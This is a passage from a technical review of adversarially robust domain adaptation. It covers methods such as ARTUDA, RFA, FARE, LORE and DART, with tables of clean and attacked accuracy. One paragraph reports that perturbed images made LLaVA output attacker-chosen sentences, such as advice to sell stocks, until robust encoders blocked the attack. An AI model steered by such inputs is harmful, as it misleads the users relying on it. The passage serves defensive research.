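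The accuracies under attack in this retest may be too high. Huang and colleagues used unusual attack settings, and an undefended CDAN network kept 12.5% accuracy on Office-31 under their AutoAttack, whereas Awais and colleagues reduced an undefended DANN to 0% with PGD. This problem doesn't affect the clean accuracies, which show that ARTUDA often misclassifies even unperturbed target images. On DomainNet, a harder dataset with 345 classes, ARTUDA's clean accuracy ranged from 12.6% to 54.2% across pairs of domains, and its accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 2.6% to 30.6%.

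## Taking robustness from a pre-trained model instead of running an attack

ARTUDA attacks the target photographs in every training step, which is slow and requires a substitute for the missing labels. A year earlier, Awais and colleagues had found a way to avoid this attack. Adaptation methods such as DANN usually start from a network already trained to classify ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, and fine-tune it by training its weights further on the new data. Awais and colleagues instead started from a network adversarially trained on ImageNet and measured how much of its robustness remained after adaptation.

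### Robust pre-training

They called this robust pre-training and changed nothing else. Fine-tuning took 30,000 updates, each on 32 labelled source images and 32 unlabelled target images, none of them perturbed. They tested the model against 20-step PGD with ε = 3/255.

On VisDA-2017 with CDAN, robust accuracy rose from 0% to 41.67%, while clean accuracy fell from 74.23% to 68.00%. With DAN, which aligns the domains using a distance measure instead of a discriminator, robust accuracy rose from 0.01% to 22.11%, but clean accuracy fell from 61.79% to 42.24%.

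For each method, these results use the pre-training budget that gave the highest robust accuracy. Awais and colleagues could identify that budget only by using the target labels. In the full results, clean accuracy falls much less with a smaller budget. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, in per cent.

| Budget in pre-training | DAN | DANN | CDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 61.79 / 0.01 | 71.34 / 0 | 74.23 / 0 |
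| 2/255 | 54.51 / 18.23 | 70.30 / 36.56 | 71.48 / 38.59 |
| 4/255 | 48.65 / 19.99 | 65.79 / 38.21 | 68.00 / 41.67 |
| 8/255 | 42.24 / 22.11 | 63.45 / 37.44 | 65.18 / 41.67 |

With a budget of 2/255, DANN lost only one point of clean accuracy and gained more than 36 points of robust accuracy.

Robust pre-training was not enough on its own. When Awais and colleagues fine-tuned the robust network on the renderings without domain alignment, its robust accuracy on photographs was at most 6.64%, with a clean accuracy of 25.67%. Only about a quarter of its correct predictions held up under attack, compared with about 60% for DANN and CDAN. Perhaps the features for photographs get worse when fine-tuning uses only renderings. On Office-31, where the domains are more alike, the network without alignment reached 41.11% under attack.

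### Why the robustness might have disappeared

Awais and colleagues thought it reasonable to expect no gain, because earlier work suggested that robustness survives only if the pre-trained features stay fixed. In *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) took adversarially trained CIFAR networks, reset the last few blocks of layers and retrained those blocks on unperturbed images. Robustness did not fall when they retrained only the final blocks, but it dropped suddenly as they included more. They concluded that robustness comes mainly from the features the earlier layers compute.

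However, keeping those layers fixed can lower both clean and robust accuracy. When Shafahi and colleagues moved a robust CIFAR-100 network to CIFAR-10 and retrained only its last layer, it reached 72.05% clean accuracy and 17.70% under 20-step PGD with ε = 8/255. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained directly on CIFAR-10 had reached 87.3% and 45.8%. Fixed layers also prevent domain adaptation from changing the features, which it must do to reduce their differences between domains.

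Resetting a block also destroys what it has learned, whereas Awais and colleagues only adjusted the existing weights. In *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022) tested this kind of fine-tuning with labelled but unperturbed images. A robust CIFAR-100 network fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 kept only 3.9% accuracy under attack, compared with 42.2% when they retrained just the last layer. But for a robust ImageNet network, full fine-tuning did better, with 38.4% compared with 15.8% for retraining the last layer. The pessimistic expectation therefore held for only one of the two starting networks. Awais and colleagues also used ImageNet networks, which may partly explain their success.

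*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025), a study of 231 models, hypothesizes that networks gradually replace robust features with fragile ones that improve accuracy on the new task. If so, the robustness that remains should depend on both the pre-trained network and how much fine-tuning changes it.

### Robust feature adaptation

With robust pre-training, a single network must provide both robustness and a good starting point for adaptation, but strongly robust ImageNet networks are less accurate than ordinary ones. Awais and colleagues separated the two roles in robust feature adaptation (RFA). The network they adapt, the student, starts with weak adversarial pre-training at ε = 1. Its teachers are four ImageNet networks with fixed weights, all more robust than the initial student. Two were trained with per-pixel perturbation limits of 2/255 and 4/255, and two with limits of 3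 and 5 on the perturbation's Euclidean length.

Each update has four steps:

1. Choose one teacher at random and pass the same batch of b unperturbed source and target images through it and the student.
2. At several layers, collect each network's activations in a matrix Q, with one row per image. Compute QQ^⊤, which compares every image in the batch with every other, and scale each row to length 1. The result is a b × b similarity matrix G.
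3. Sum the squared differences between the teacher's and the student's matrices:

$$L_{RFA} = \sum_{l} \frac{1}{b^2}\left\|G_T^{(l)} - G_S^{(l)}\right\|_F^2,$$

where l runs over the layers, T and S stand for teacher and student, and the norm squared is the sum of all squared entries.

4. Update the student to reduce the joint loss

$$L = L_{C} + L_{DA} + \alpha L_{RFA},$$

where L_C is the classification loss on the labelled source images, L_DA is the loss of the chosen adaptation method, and α is 1,000, which brings the third term to about the same size as the second.

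Suppose a batch contains two photographs of trains and one of a horse, and a teacher gives both trains the features (1, 0) and the horse (0, 1). The teacher's similarity matrix has the rows (0.71, 0.71, 0), (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A student that gives the trains (0, 1) and the horse (1, 0) has the same matrix, so the loss is zero. If the student instead gives the second train the same features as the horse, the loss is about 0.24.

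The student therefore has to copy which images the teacher represents as similar, but it can use different features to do so. Awais and colleagues preferred this to matching the features directly because the student has already learned its own features, which need not be in the same order as the teacher's. With CDAN on VisDA-2017, minimizing the squared distance between the two networks' features gave 58.16% clean and 1.76% robust accuracy, compared with 72.03% and 43.49% for matching similarity matrices.

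RFA needs no target labels or attack, only an extra forward pass through the teacher. But the loss compares the networks only on unperturbed images, so a student could match every similarity matrix and still be easy to attack. This seems to happen when the student starts from ordinary pre-training. With MDD, an adaptation method that uses a second classifier instead of a domain discriminator, Awais and colleagues measured 7.63% robust accuracy for such a student, against 40.61% for one with weak adversarial pre-training. Most of the robustness therefore depends on the student's starting weights.

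The teachers still add robustness beyond what pre-training provides. In another test with MDD, robust pre-training alone gave 71.95% clean and 28.21% robust accuracy, while RFA gave 73.45% and 40.87%. When the number of PGD steps was raised from 20 to 100, RFA's robust accuracy fell only slightly, to 40.11%, while that of robust pre-training fell to 24.69%. Other groups have since tested RFA with AutoAttack and larger budgets.

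### Where RFA helped and where it did not

On VisDA-2017, Awais and colleagues compared RFA with ordinary and robust pre-training. The robust pre-training results use the budget that gave each method its highest robust accuracy. The table omits robust accuracy after ordinary pre-training, which was 4.03% with MDD and at most 0.01% with the other methods.

| Adaptation method | Clean, ordinary pre-training | Clean, robust pre-training | Clean, RFA | Attacked, robust pre-training | Attacked, RFA |
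|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDD | 72.20% | 67.72% | 72.90% | 39.50% | 47.66% |
| CDAN | 74.23% | 68.00% | 72.03% | 41.67% | 43.49% |
| JAN | 63.70% | 55.08% | 62.95% | 32.15% | 32.81% |
| DAN | 61.79% | 42.24% | 55.70% | 22.11% | 21.59% |
| DANN | 71.34% | 65.79% | 65.32% | 38.21% | 34.11% |
| None | 43.05% | 25.67% | 44.65% | 6.64% | 11.10% |

RFA's advantage was clearest with MDD. With CDAN and JAN, RFA mainly recovered clean accuracy that robust pre-training had lost, and added only 1.8 and 0.7 points of robustness. With DAN, it was half a point less robust than robust pre-training, although its clean accuracy was 13 points higher.

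With DANN, RFA had worse clean and robust accuracy. The gap is larger against robust pre-training at 2/255, which had 5.0 points higher clean accuracy and 2.5 points higher robust accuracy. With DAN and CDAN, comparing against this smaller budget removes much of RFA's advantage in clean accuracy, leaving 1.2 and 0.6 points. RFA is still more robust in these two comparisons, by 3.4 and 4.9 points.

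Lo and Patel compared their ARTUDA results with the published RFA results under 20-step PGD. With DANN, ARTUDA's robust accuracy was 6.6 points higher than RFA's, at almost the same clean accuracy. With CDAN, robust accuracy was nearly equal (43.6% for ARTUDA and 43.5% for RFA), but RFA's clean accuracy was four points higher. Attacking the target images during training therefore did not give a consistent advantage over copying features from ImageNet networks.

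### What the teacher brings with it

RFA uses no target labels, but its teachers learned through ordinary adversarial training, which used ImageNet labels in both steps. Robust pre-training and the weakly robust student depend on those labels too. ImageNet also consists of photographs, like the target domain of VisDA-2017, and includes many similar objects, so the labelled training data covers more than the renderings.

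Lo and Patel criticised RFA as highly sensitive to the teachers' budget, architecture and number, and noted that adversarial training on ImageNet takes a lot of compute for anyone who cannot find a suitable network. The results by Awais and colleagues only partly support the criticism about sensitivity. Using several teachers instead of one raised clean accuracy from 70.31% to 73.45%, but robust accuracy only from 40.15% to 40.87%. Architecture mattered more: with MDD, RFA reached 36.46% robust accuracy on an 18-layer ResNet, 47.66% on the 50-layer one and 50.47% on a wider version. The budget matters for robust pre-training, as the first table shows, but the best value differs between adaptation methods, and someone without target labels has no direct way to find it.

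The target images do not have to look like ImageNet photographs. Awais and colleagues also tested RFA on PACS, a dataset of images in four styles, by training on three styles and testing on the fourth. Robust accuracy was 62.82% on sketches, 40.00% on photographs and 23.15% on paintings. It may be higher on sketches because they are simpler.

Weak adversarial pre-training can improve clean accuracy. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) reports that robust networks matched or beat ordinary ones on 12 classification tasks after fine-tuning, despite being less accurate on ImageNet. Using very small pre-training budgets, much smaller than those of the teachers that made RFA robust, Awais and colleagues raised the clean accuracy of MDD on VisDA-2017 from 72.20% to 75.64%, and to 79.42% with RFA.

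### Attacking an image's embedding

RFA combines robust teachers with unperturbed images. The opposite combination, an ordinary teacher with an attack, also works without labels. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) uses it to protect CLIP, a model with an image encoder and a text encoder. These turn pictures and phrases into lists of numbers of the same length, called embeddings. To classify a picture, CLIP compares its embedding with those of phrases such as "A photo of a train" and chooses the phrase with the highest cosine similarity, which measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no training on the new classes.

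Their method, FARE, keeps a frozen copy of the original image encoder φ₀ as the teacher and fine-tunes a second copy φ to minimise

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \left\|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi_0(x)\right\|_2^2.$$

The attack perturbs the image to move the student's embedding as far as possible from φ₀'s embedding of the clean image, and the outer step trains the student to reduce that distance. φ₀ is a fixed teacher that receives only clean images, so it need not be robust, and a student that gave every image the same embedding would have a high loss.

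Schlarmann and colleagues used FARE to fine-tune CLIP for two passes through ImageNet, with a ten-step attack and no labels. This took about 0.2% of the computing time of CLIP's original training. However, CLIP had learned from 400 million images paired with text, and that text supplies the information about classes that FARE preserves.

They compared FARE with TeCoA, a supervised method that fine-tunes the same encoder with ImageNet labels in both steps. The attacks were two 100-step versions of PGD from AutoAttack, with ε = 4/255. "Other datasets" is the average over 13 datasets that neither method used for fine-tuning.

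| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | Other datasets, clean | Other datasets, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 80.2% | 37.3% | 60.0% | 27.0% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 74.2% | 16.6% | 67.0% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 75.2% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 31.9% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 70.4% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 32.4% |

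With training at 4/255, labels raised robust accuracy on ImageNet by 11 points. On the other datasets, the two methods were about equally robust, and FARE's clean accuracy was 6.9 points higher. TeCoA fits the image embeddings to the names of the ImageNet classes, and its loss has no term that preserves the embeddings' relation to other words. In *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models*, Nguyen, Dong and colleagues (2026) also describe text-guided training as better on known classes and embedding-based training as better at transferring to unseen datasets. They train one encoder of each kind, have each learn from the other's clean outputs, and average their weights into a single model.

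The average for the other datasets includes PCAM, a two-class dataset of tissue images, on which FARE trained at 4/255 scored 50.0% without an attack and 50.2% with one. These scores are no better than guessing, so they are little evidence of useful robustness. A classifier that gives nearly every image the same label is very robust, as are the constant classifiers that satisfy a consistency loss.

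The robust encoder can also replace the original in larger systems without retraining them. One such system is LLaVA, which uses CLIP's encoder to answer questions about images. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA output chosen sentences, such as advice to sell stocks, by perturbing images with up to 10,000 attack steps at ε = 4/255. All 150 attempts succeeded with the original encoder, and none succeeded with FARE or TeCoA encoders trained at the same ε.

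### Later versions of the embedding attack

FARE's loss becomes harder to minimise at larger budgets. Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025), in *LORE*, found that clean accuracy dropped sharply early in fine-tuning at 8/255 and 10/255, and that the encoder could permanently lose some of what it had learned. They kept the same attack but added a limit on how far the embedding of each clean image may move:

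$$\|\phi(x) - \phi_0(x)\|_2^2 \le \rho\,\|\phi_0(x)\|_2^2.$$

A small second network sets each image's penalty for exceeding this limit, and training raises the penalty where the encoder exceeds it. In the paper's tests, this gave higher robust accuracy than FARE at similar or better clean accuracy. Adding a fixed penalty for moving clean embeddings gave a worse trade-off.

Other comparisons are less favourable to FARE. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) reports that FARE was less robust than supervised fine-tuning against a ten-step attack at 1/255, and attributes this to FARE's encoder remaining more sensitive to small pixel changes. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) compares encoders inside larger models, including some adversarially trained on a much larger scale. Under an attack at 8/255 that reduced the original CLIP's score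 to 0 on two benchmarks, FARE scored 19.1 and 14.2, while the best large-scale encoder scored 37.6 and 25.9. This FARE encoder was trained at only 4/255, but the gap suggests that adversarial training can achieve much more robustness than FARE gets from two passes through ImageNet.

FARE does not depend on CLIP's text encoder. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) applies it to DINO, which has only an image encoder. If a model has a text encoder, FARE leaves it unprotected, so the model is still vulnerable to an attacker who can change the text. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) therefore proposes making the text encoder robust as well.

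### What a stable embedding guarantees

Schlarmann and colleagues proved that if two image embeddings u and v are close, their cosine similarities to any text embedding t are close too:

$$|\cos(u,t) - \cos(v,t)| \le \frac{2\,\|u-v\|_2}{\max(\|u\|_2, \|v\|_2)}.$$

Suppose the original embedding of a photograph has length 10, and no perturbation within the budget can move the new encoder's embedding more than 0.5 away from it. Each similarity can then change by at most 0.1. If the original encoder's first choice leads the second by more than 0.2, no such perturbation can change the answer. This holds for any set of class names, including names chosen after fine-tuning.

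The bound can be too loose to be useful. For clean images, the limit in LORE guarantees that no similarity changes by more than 2√ρ. With ρ = 0.1, a value Khodabandeh and colleagues used, the bound allows a change of up to 0.63 on a scale from −1 to 1.

Nern and colleagues proved a similar result for a linear classifier trained on top of fixed features g(x). If class y has the highest score f_y, the prediction cannot change as long as

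$$\|g(x+\delta) - g(x)\|_2 \le \min_{j \ne y} \frac{f_y - f_j}{\|W_y - W_j\|_2},$$

where W_j is the list of weights for class j. If the two highest scores differ by 3 and their weight lists are a distance of 2 apart, an attacker must move the features by more than 1.5 to swap them. In their experiments with a robust ImageNet network, 56.2% of test images in a set of landscape and building photographs met this condition, and all of those withstood the attack. In total, 85.3% of the images did, so the condition misses many robust predictions.

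The left-hand side needs no labels, so anyone can estimate it on an unlabelled target domain before training a classifier. Nern and colleagues found that the average shift under attack was 1.27 on ImageNet and 2.75 on the landscape and building photographs, but 15.7 on CIFAR-10 and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing. With a new last layer, accuracy under attack was 16% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on Fashion-MNIST. However, PGD gives only a lower bound on how far an attack can move the features, and a guarantee would need an upper bound.

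The estimate also stops being useful once fine-tuning changes the features. Nern and colleagues found no relation between the shift measured before full fine-tuning and the robustness left afterwards. The estimate therefore could not have predicted the results of Awais and colleagues, whose adaptation methods update the whole network.

Like a low consistency loss, a stable embedding stabilizes wrong predictions as well as right ones, including the errors that a classifier trained on renderings makes on photographs. Stability on one kind of image also may not extend to another. After FARE fine-tuning on ImageNet at 4/255, CLIP's clean accuracy on EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images, fell from 62.6% to 18.3%, and its accuracy under attack was 11.1%.

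The embedding attack needs no labels, so fine-tuning could use the target images themselves. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) supports this for a different task, applying FARE to the image encoders of world models, which predict how an environment will change. It reports that fine-tuning on images from the task itself was important, whereas Schlarmann and colleagues got good results with ImageNet alone.

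## A bound on target error and a test on 46 domain pairs

Lo and Patel arrived at ARTUDA by trying out losses, and the robustness in RFA came from networks already trained on ImageNet. Neither method rests on a theory of which terms a robust adaptation loss should contain. Wang and colleagues started from such a theory, a 2010 bound on target error, and extended it to attacked images. They named the resulting method DART, for divergence-aware adversarial training, and compared it with eight other methods on 46 pairs of domains. One of those methods, ordinary adversarial training on pseudo-labels, did nearly as well as DART in several tests, although Lo and Patel had found that pseudo-labels failed.

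### Three terms that limit target error

Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked when a classifier trained on source data should also work on target data. For problems with two classes, their bound is

$$\mathrm{err}_T(h) \;\le\; \mathrm{err}_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) + \gamma.$$

Here err_S(h) and err_T(h) are the shares of source and target images that the classifier h gets wrong. We can estimate the source error directly because the source images have labels.

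The second term measures how different the two domains are for the set 𝓗 of classifiers that training could produce. Any two classifiers in 𝓗 disagree on some share of the source images and some share of the target images. The divergence d is twice the largest gap between these two shares over all pairs of classifiers. Because d depends only on the images, estimating it needs no labels.

The last term, γ, is the smallest sum of source error and target error over all classifiers in 𝓗. The classifier that achieves it is called the best joint classifier. γ depends on the target labels.

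The proof uses the same reasoning as the earlier bound on a student's error, with the best joint classifier h\* as the teacher. If h misclassifies a target image, either h disagrees with h\* or h\* is wrong too. Suppose h is wrong on 5% of source images, while h\* is wrong on 2% of source images and 4% of target images. The two can then disagree on at most 7% of source images. If disagreement rates differ by at most 10 points between the domains, h and h\* disagree on at most 17% of target images, so h is wrong on at most 21% of them.

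The bound is useless if 𝓗 is too flexible. Suppose 𝓗 includes a classifier that answers "cat" for every image and another that answers "cat" for renderings and "dog" for photographs. They agree on every source image but disagree on every target image, so the second term alone is 100%. A large network can easily tell renderings from photographs by their pixels. DANN and similar methods therefore try to reduce the divergence between the two domains' features, and use the discriminator's success to estimate it.

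### Two labellings of the same photographs

Reducing the first two terms lowers target error only if γ is small, and we cannot tell from unlabelled images whether it is. Suppose a network describes each image by one number z between 0 and 1, and alignment has given z the same distribution in both domains. Every rendering with z above 0.5 shows a dog, and every other rendering shows a cat. The photographs could follow the same rule, or they could follow the opposite rule, with cats above 0.5 and dogs elsewhere.

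| For the classifier "dog if z > 0.5" | First labelling | Second labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Source error | 0% | 0% |
| Divergence | 0 | 0 |
| Error of the best joint classifier, γ | 0% | 100% |
| Target error | 0% | 100% |

In the second case, γ is 100% because any classifier that uses z gains on one domain exactly what it loses on the other. The labelled renderings and unlabelled photographs are identical in the two cases, so a training algorithm cannot tell the cases apart. The two target errors of any classifier it produces add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or more.

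In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (2010), Ben David, Lu and colleagues proved more general results of this kind. They studied three assumptions: that the unlabelled distributions are similar, that some classifier in 𝓗 has low error on both domains, and that any given input has the same label probabilities in both. The third assumption, covariate shift, excludes the example above, where the same z has different labels in the two domains. They proved that if either of the first two assumptions is missing, the remaining two cannot guarantee success for any algorithm that has no target labels.

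They also examined the popular remedy of giving more weight to source examples that resemble the target data. For some pairs of tasks that the learner cannot tell apart, this reweighting greatly improves the result on one task and makes it much worse on the other.

Even when adaptation is possible, it can take a lot of data. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner proved that even under very strong assumptions about how the domains are related, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some of their settings, however, most of these examples can be unlabelled target data, and the labelled source sample can stay about as small as in ordinary learning.

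The theorems describe worst cases, and real photographs do not have swapped labels. DANN's large accuracy gain on VisDA-2017 suggests that γ is fairly small there. But alignment can increase γ when the classes have different frequencies in the two domains. Cars make up 8.4% of the VisDA-2017 renderings and 18.8% of the photographs. If the features had exactly the same distribution in both domains, any classifier using them would predict "car" equally often in both. A classifier with no errors on the renderings would therefore label only 8.4% of the photographs "car" and miss the cars in at least 10.4% of all the photographs.

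*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) examines the information that features lose when training makes them similar across domains. The features may keep the information needed to classify source examples but lose what is needed to classify target examples. The resulting error on the target can't be measured without target labels.

### The bound under attack

An attacker who perturbs every target image turns the target dataset into a different one with the same labels. The 2010 bound applies to each dataset that the attacker could produce, and the robust error is the error on the worst of them. We can therefore bound the robust error by taking the worst case of the terms that depend on the target images. Wang and colleagues' version is

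$$\mathrm{err}^{\mathrm{rob}}_T(h) \;\le\; \mathrm{err}_S(h) + \max_{\tilde{X}_T}\left[\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(X_S, \tilde{X}_T) + 2\gamma(\tilde{X}_T)\right] + \text{sampling error},$$

where X̃_T is the target sample with every image perturbed within the budget. The factors are twice as large as in the original bound because the proof bounds the divergence and the joint error separately, then combines them under one maximum. Most of the work in the proof goes into the sampling error, which covers the difference between a finite sample and the whole distribution. It shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size.

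The source error in this bound is the error on clean source images, so the theory does not require an attack on the source. The other two terms can be much larger under attack. An attacker may be able to make photographs look less like renderings to the network, which increases the divergence. If the features are fragile, the attacker may also be able to give a train the features of a horse. No last layer could then classify both correctly, and γ would be large even if it was small for clean images.

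Ordinary adaptation methods assume that γ is small and ignore it. Wang and colleagues thought this assumption was less safe under attack, so they included γ in training.

### From the bound to a training loss

To minimise γ directly, training would have to find a new best joint classifier after every update. Wang and colleagues avoided this by using the current network instead. Since γ is the smallest possible sum of source and target errors, it cannot exceed the current network's sum. This gives

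$$\mathrm{err}^{\mathrm{rob}}_T(h) \;\le\; 3\,\mathrm{err}_S(h) + \max_{\tilde{X}_T}\left[\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(X_S, \tilde{X}_T) + 2\,\mathrm{err}(h;\tilde{X}_T, Y_T)\right] + \text{sampling error},$$

where Y_T is the list of true target labels.

However, the right-hand side now contains twice the network's robust error on the target sample, and that error is almost the same as the quantity on the left. Any error is at most twice itself, so the inequality would hold, up to sampling error, whatever the other terms were. The bound can suggest what a loss might contain, but it doesn't guarantee that minimising the loss will work.

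The true labels are still missing, and pseudo-labels take their place here. Wang and colleagues also replaced the error counts with cross-entropy, the divergence with the alignment loss Ω of an existing adaptation method, and the fixed factors with adjustable weights. Divergence-aware DART solves

$$\min_{\theta}\; L(\theta, \tilde{x}_s, y_s) + \max_{\tilde{x}_t}\Big[\lambda_1\,\Omega(\tilde{x}_s, \tilde{x}_t) + \lambda_2\, L(\theta, \tilde{x}_t, \hat{y}_t)\Big],$$

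where ŷ_t is the pseudo-label. The source images x̃_s can be clean, attacked using their true labels, or attacked using the KL divergence from TRADES, which gives three variants of the method.

With DANN as the adaptation method, Ω is the negative of the discriminator's loss. A single attack on a photograph therefore aims to make the pseudo-label less likely and the image easier for the discriminator to recognise as a photograph. The outer step trains the network to resist both changes. ARTUDA also aligns perturbed photographs with renderings, but its attack is based only on the change in predicted class probabilities.

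Training proceeds as follows:

1. Train an undefended DANN, and use it to assign a pseudo-label to every target image.
2. Starting from the weights of that DANN, update the network on batches of source images and attacked target images.
3. At regular intervals, estimate the network's clean accuracy on the target. If it is higher than that of the network that supplied the current pseudo-labels, relabel all the target images with the new network.

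The third step requires some way to estimate target accuracy. In the experiments, Wang and colleagues used labelled target images for this.

### The DomainRobust benchmark

To test the method, Wang and colleagues built DomainRobust, a public testbed with four groups of datasets. The first group contains five collections of digits: MNIST, SVHN, scanned digits from US envelopes (USPS), computer-generated digits on random backgrounds (SYN), and MNIST digits pasted onto patches of colour photographs (MNIST-M). The other groups are Office-Home, PACS and VisDA-2017. Each domain serves as the source for every other domain in its group, which gives 20 pairs for the digits, 12 each for Office-Home and PACS, and two for VisDA-2017.

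They compared 11 entries, including the three variants of their own method. For each entry on each domain pair, they tried 20 random combinations of settings such as the learning rate and the loss weights, or 10 on VisDA-2017, and ran the whole process three times. This meant training 29,700 models.

All the main tests used a budget of 2/255. Training used five PGD steps of size 1/255 from a random start. The steps total more than the full width of the permitted range, so the attack can cross from one side to the other. In the later version of the paper, Wang and colleagues note that a similar search at 8/255 would need at least 17 steps, which was too much computation for so many models.

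The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under 20-step PGD, both in per cent and averaged over the pairs in each group. SRoUDA is an earlier method that keeps adjusting its pseudo-labels during training.

| Method | Digits | Office-Home | PACS | VisDA-2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended DANN | 69.9 / 53.9 | 57.4 / 1.5 | 81.1 / 11.0 | 73.0 / 0.6 |
| Adversarial training on source only | 71.5 / 62.0 | 49.7 / 31.2 | 65.7 / 48.2 | 36.2 / 29.8 |
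| ARTUDA | 74.3 / 70.6 | 54.6 / 39.0 | 74.6 / 60.5 | 58.9 / 47.6 |
| SRoUDA | 73.7 / 69.2 | 51.3 / 40.6 | 76.1 / 65.3 | 64.7 / 53.2 |
| Adversarial training on pseudo-labels | 73.8 / 68.9 | 52.7 / 40.5 | 82.0 / 70.0 | 77.7 / 70.2 |
| TRADES on pseudo-labels | 73.9 / 69.8 | 53.0 / 41.4 | 82.7 / 71.7 | 76.6 / 69.7 |
| Divergence-aware DART, clean source | 78.3 / 74.5 | 56.4 / 40.7 | 85.5 / 73.3 | 78.4 / 71.7 |
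| Divergence-aware DART, attacked source | 77.8 / 74.0 | 55.6 / 42.6 | 84.4 / 72.7 | 77.6 / 70.9 |

AutoAttack lowered average accuracy by at most about a point more than PGD did for the pseudo-label baselines and divergence-aware DART. On one PACS pair, Wang and colleagues also found that accuracy fell to zero for large enough perturbations and that using more than 20 PGD steps did not lower it further. These checks showed no sign of masked gradients.

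At least one of the three variants of divergence-aware DART had the highest robust accuracy on 33 of the 46 pairs under PGD and 34 under AutoAttack. With three variants, DART had more chances to come first than ARTUDA or SRoUDA, which had one entry each. Among the variants, the attacked-source variant did best on 17 pairs, the KL-source variant on 16 and the clean-source variant on 13, so someone applying DART to a new domain would have to choose between them.

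The two pseudo-label baselines are much simpler. They train on the target images alone, using labels that an undefended DANN assigned once at the start. According to Wang and colleagues, earlier work on robust adaptation had not tested these baselines. On PACS and VisDA-2017, the baselines beat ARTUDA and SRoUDA by a wide margin.

The best variant of divergence-aware DART beat the better of these baselines in each group, by 4.7 points under PGD on the digits but by only 1.2 to 1.6 points elsewhere. On VisDA-2017, it gained nothing from renderings to photographs, where adversarial training on pseudo-labels reached 69.6% clean accuracy and 58.3% under PGD, while divergence-aware DART with clean source images reached 69.5% and 58.0%. Its small lead on that dataset comes entirely from the photographs-to-renderings direction, where its accuracy under PGD was 85.3%, compared with 82.0% for the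 baseline.

Much of the gain on the digits comes from pairs where the initial pseudo-labels were poor and could improve. From MNIST-M to SYN, the undefended DANN classified 69.0% of clean images correctly. TRADES trained on DANN's pseudo-labels reached 77.7% clean accuracy and 72.0% under PGD, while divergence-aware DART reached 92.6% and 88.3%. ARTUDA did about as well as DART on this pair (92.3% and 88.5%), probably because, like DART, it continues to align the domains during training.

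No method helped much when the domains were too far apart. From MNIST to SVHN, the highest clean accuracy was 25.5%, compared with about 10% for guessing. On some other pairs, the source images seemed to hurt performance. When no variant of divergence-aware DART was among the top two, TRADES on pseudo-labels was the best method. The later version of the paper suggests that source data may not always help robustness, particularly when the source is simple and the target is complex.

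Training only on pseudo-labelled target images lowers accuracy on the source domain, which matters if the classifier must also work there. On VisDA-2017, a classifier adversarially trained this way had 37.7% clean accuracy and 28.7% accuracy under PGD on source test images, compared with 77.8% and 64.3% for divergence-aware DART trained with attacked source images.

### Fixed and updated pseudo-labels

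Unlike the simple baselines, divergence-aware DART trains on source images while aligning the domains, and it updates its pseudo-labels. Wang and colleagues tested these two differences on three domain pairs. Each cell gives percentage accuracy on clean images, then under PGD at 2/255. "Checked" means new pseudo-labels replaced the old ones only when measured target accuracy had improved.

| Method | Pseudo-labels | SVHN to MNIST | SYN to MNIST-M | Photographs to sketches |
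|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Fixed | 87.5 / 85.8 | 65.9 / 55.8 | 78.2 / 75.5 |
| Adversarial training | Checked | 91.4 / 90.2 | 67.7 / 58.6 | 79.6 / 76.3 |
| TRADES | Fixed | 86.6 / 84.8 | 66.5 / 58.6 | 78.7 / 75.3 |
| TRADES | Checked | 97.1 / 96.6 | 68.5 / 63.2 | 78.5 / 76.4 |
| Divergence-aware DART | Fixed | 87.3 / 85.2 | 65.6 / 56.0 | 79.3 / 75.7 |
| Divergence-aware DART | Current network's own | 96.9 / 95.9 | 70.6 / 63.5 | 75.5 / 68.6 |
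| Divergence-aware DART | Checked | 98.7 / 98.2 | 75.2 / 66.7 | 82.5 / 79.9 |

With fixed pseudo-labels, the source images and alignment term in divergence-aware DART added almost nothing to plain adversarial training. The differences under PGD were −0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 points. With checked updates, they were 8.0, 8.1 and 3.6 points. This is probably because alignment helps the network correct some of the first labels, but the correction has little effect if the network keeps training on the old ones.

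Updating the labels also accounts for a large part of the method's lead over TRADES. From SVHN to MNIST, checked label updates alone raised TRADES from 84.8% to 96.6%, and divergence-aware DART added 1.6 points. But from photographs to sketches, the updates raised TRADES by only 1.1 points, and DART added another 3.5.

Labels from the current network worked better than fixed labels on the two pairs of digit datasets, but from photographs to sketches, accuracy under PGD was 7.1 points lower with them. In the later version, Wang and colleagues nevertheless call it unsurprising that the current network's labels work better. A network that trains on its own predictions can reinforce its mistakes, and the accuracy check prevents a worse network from supplying the labels.

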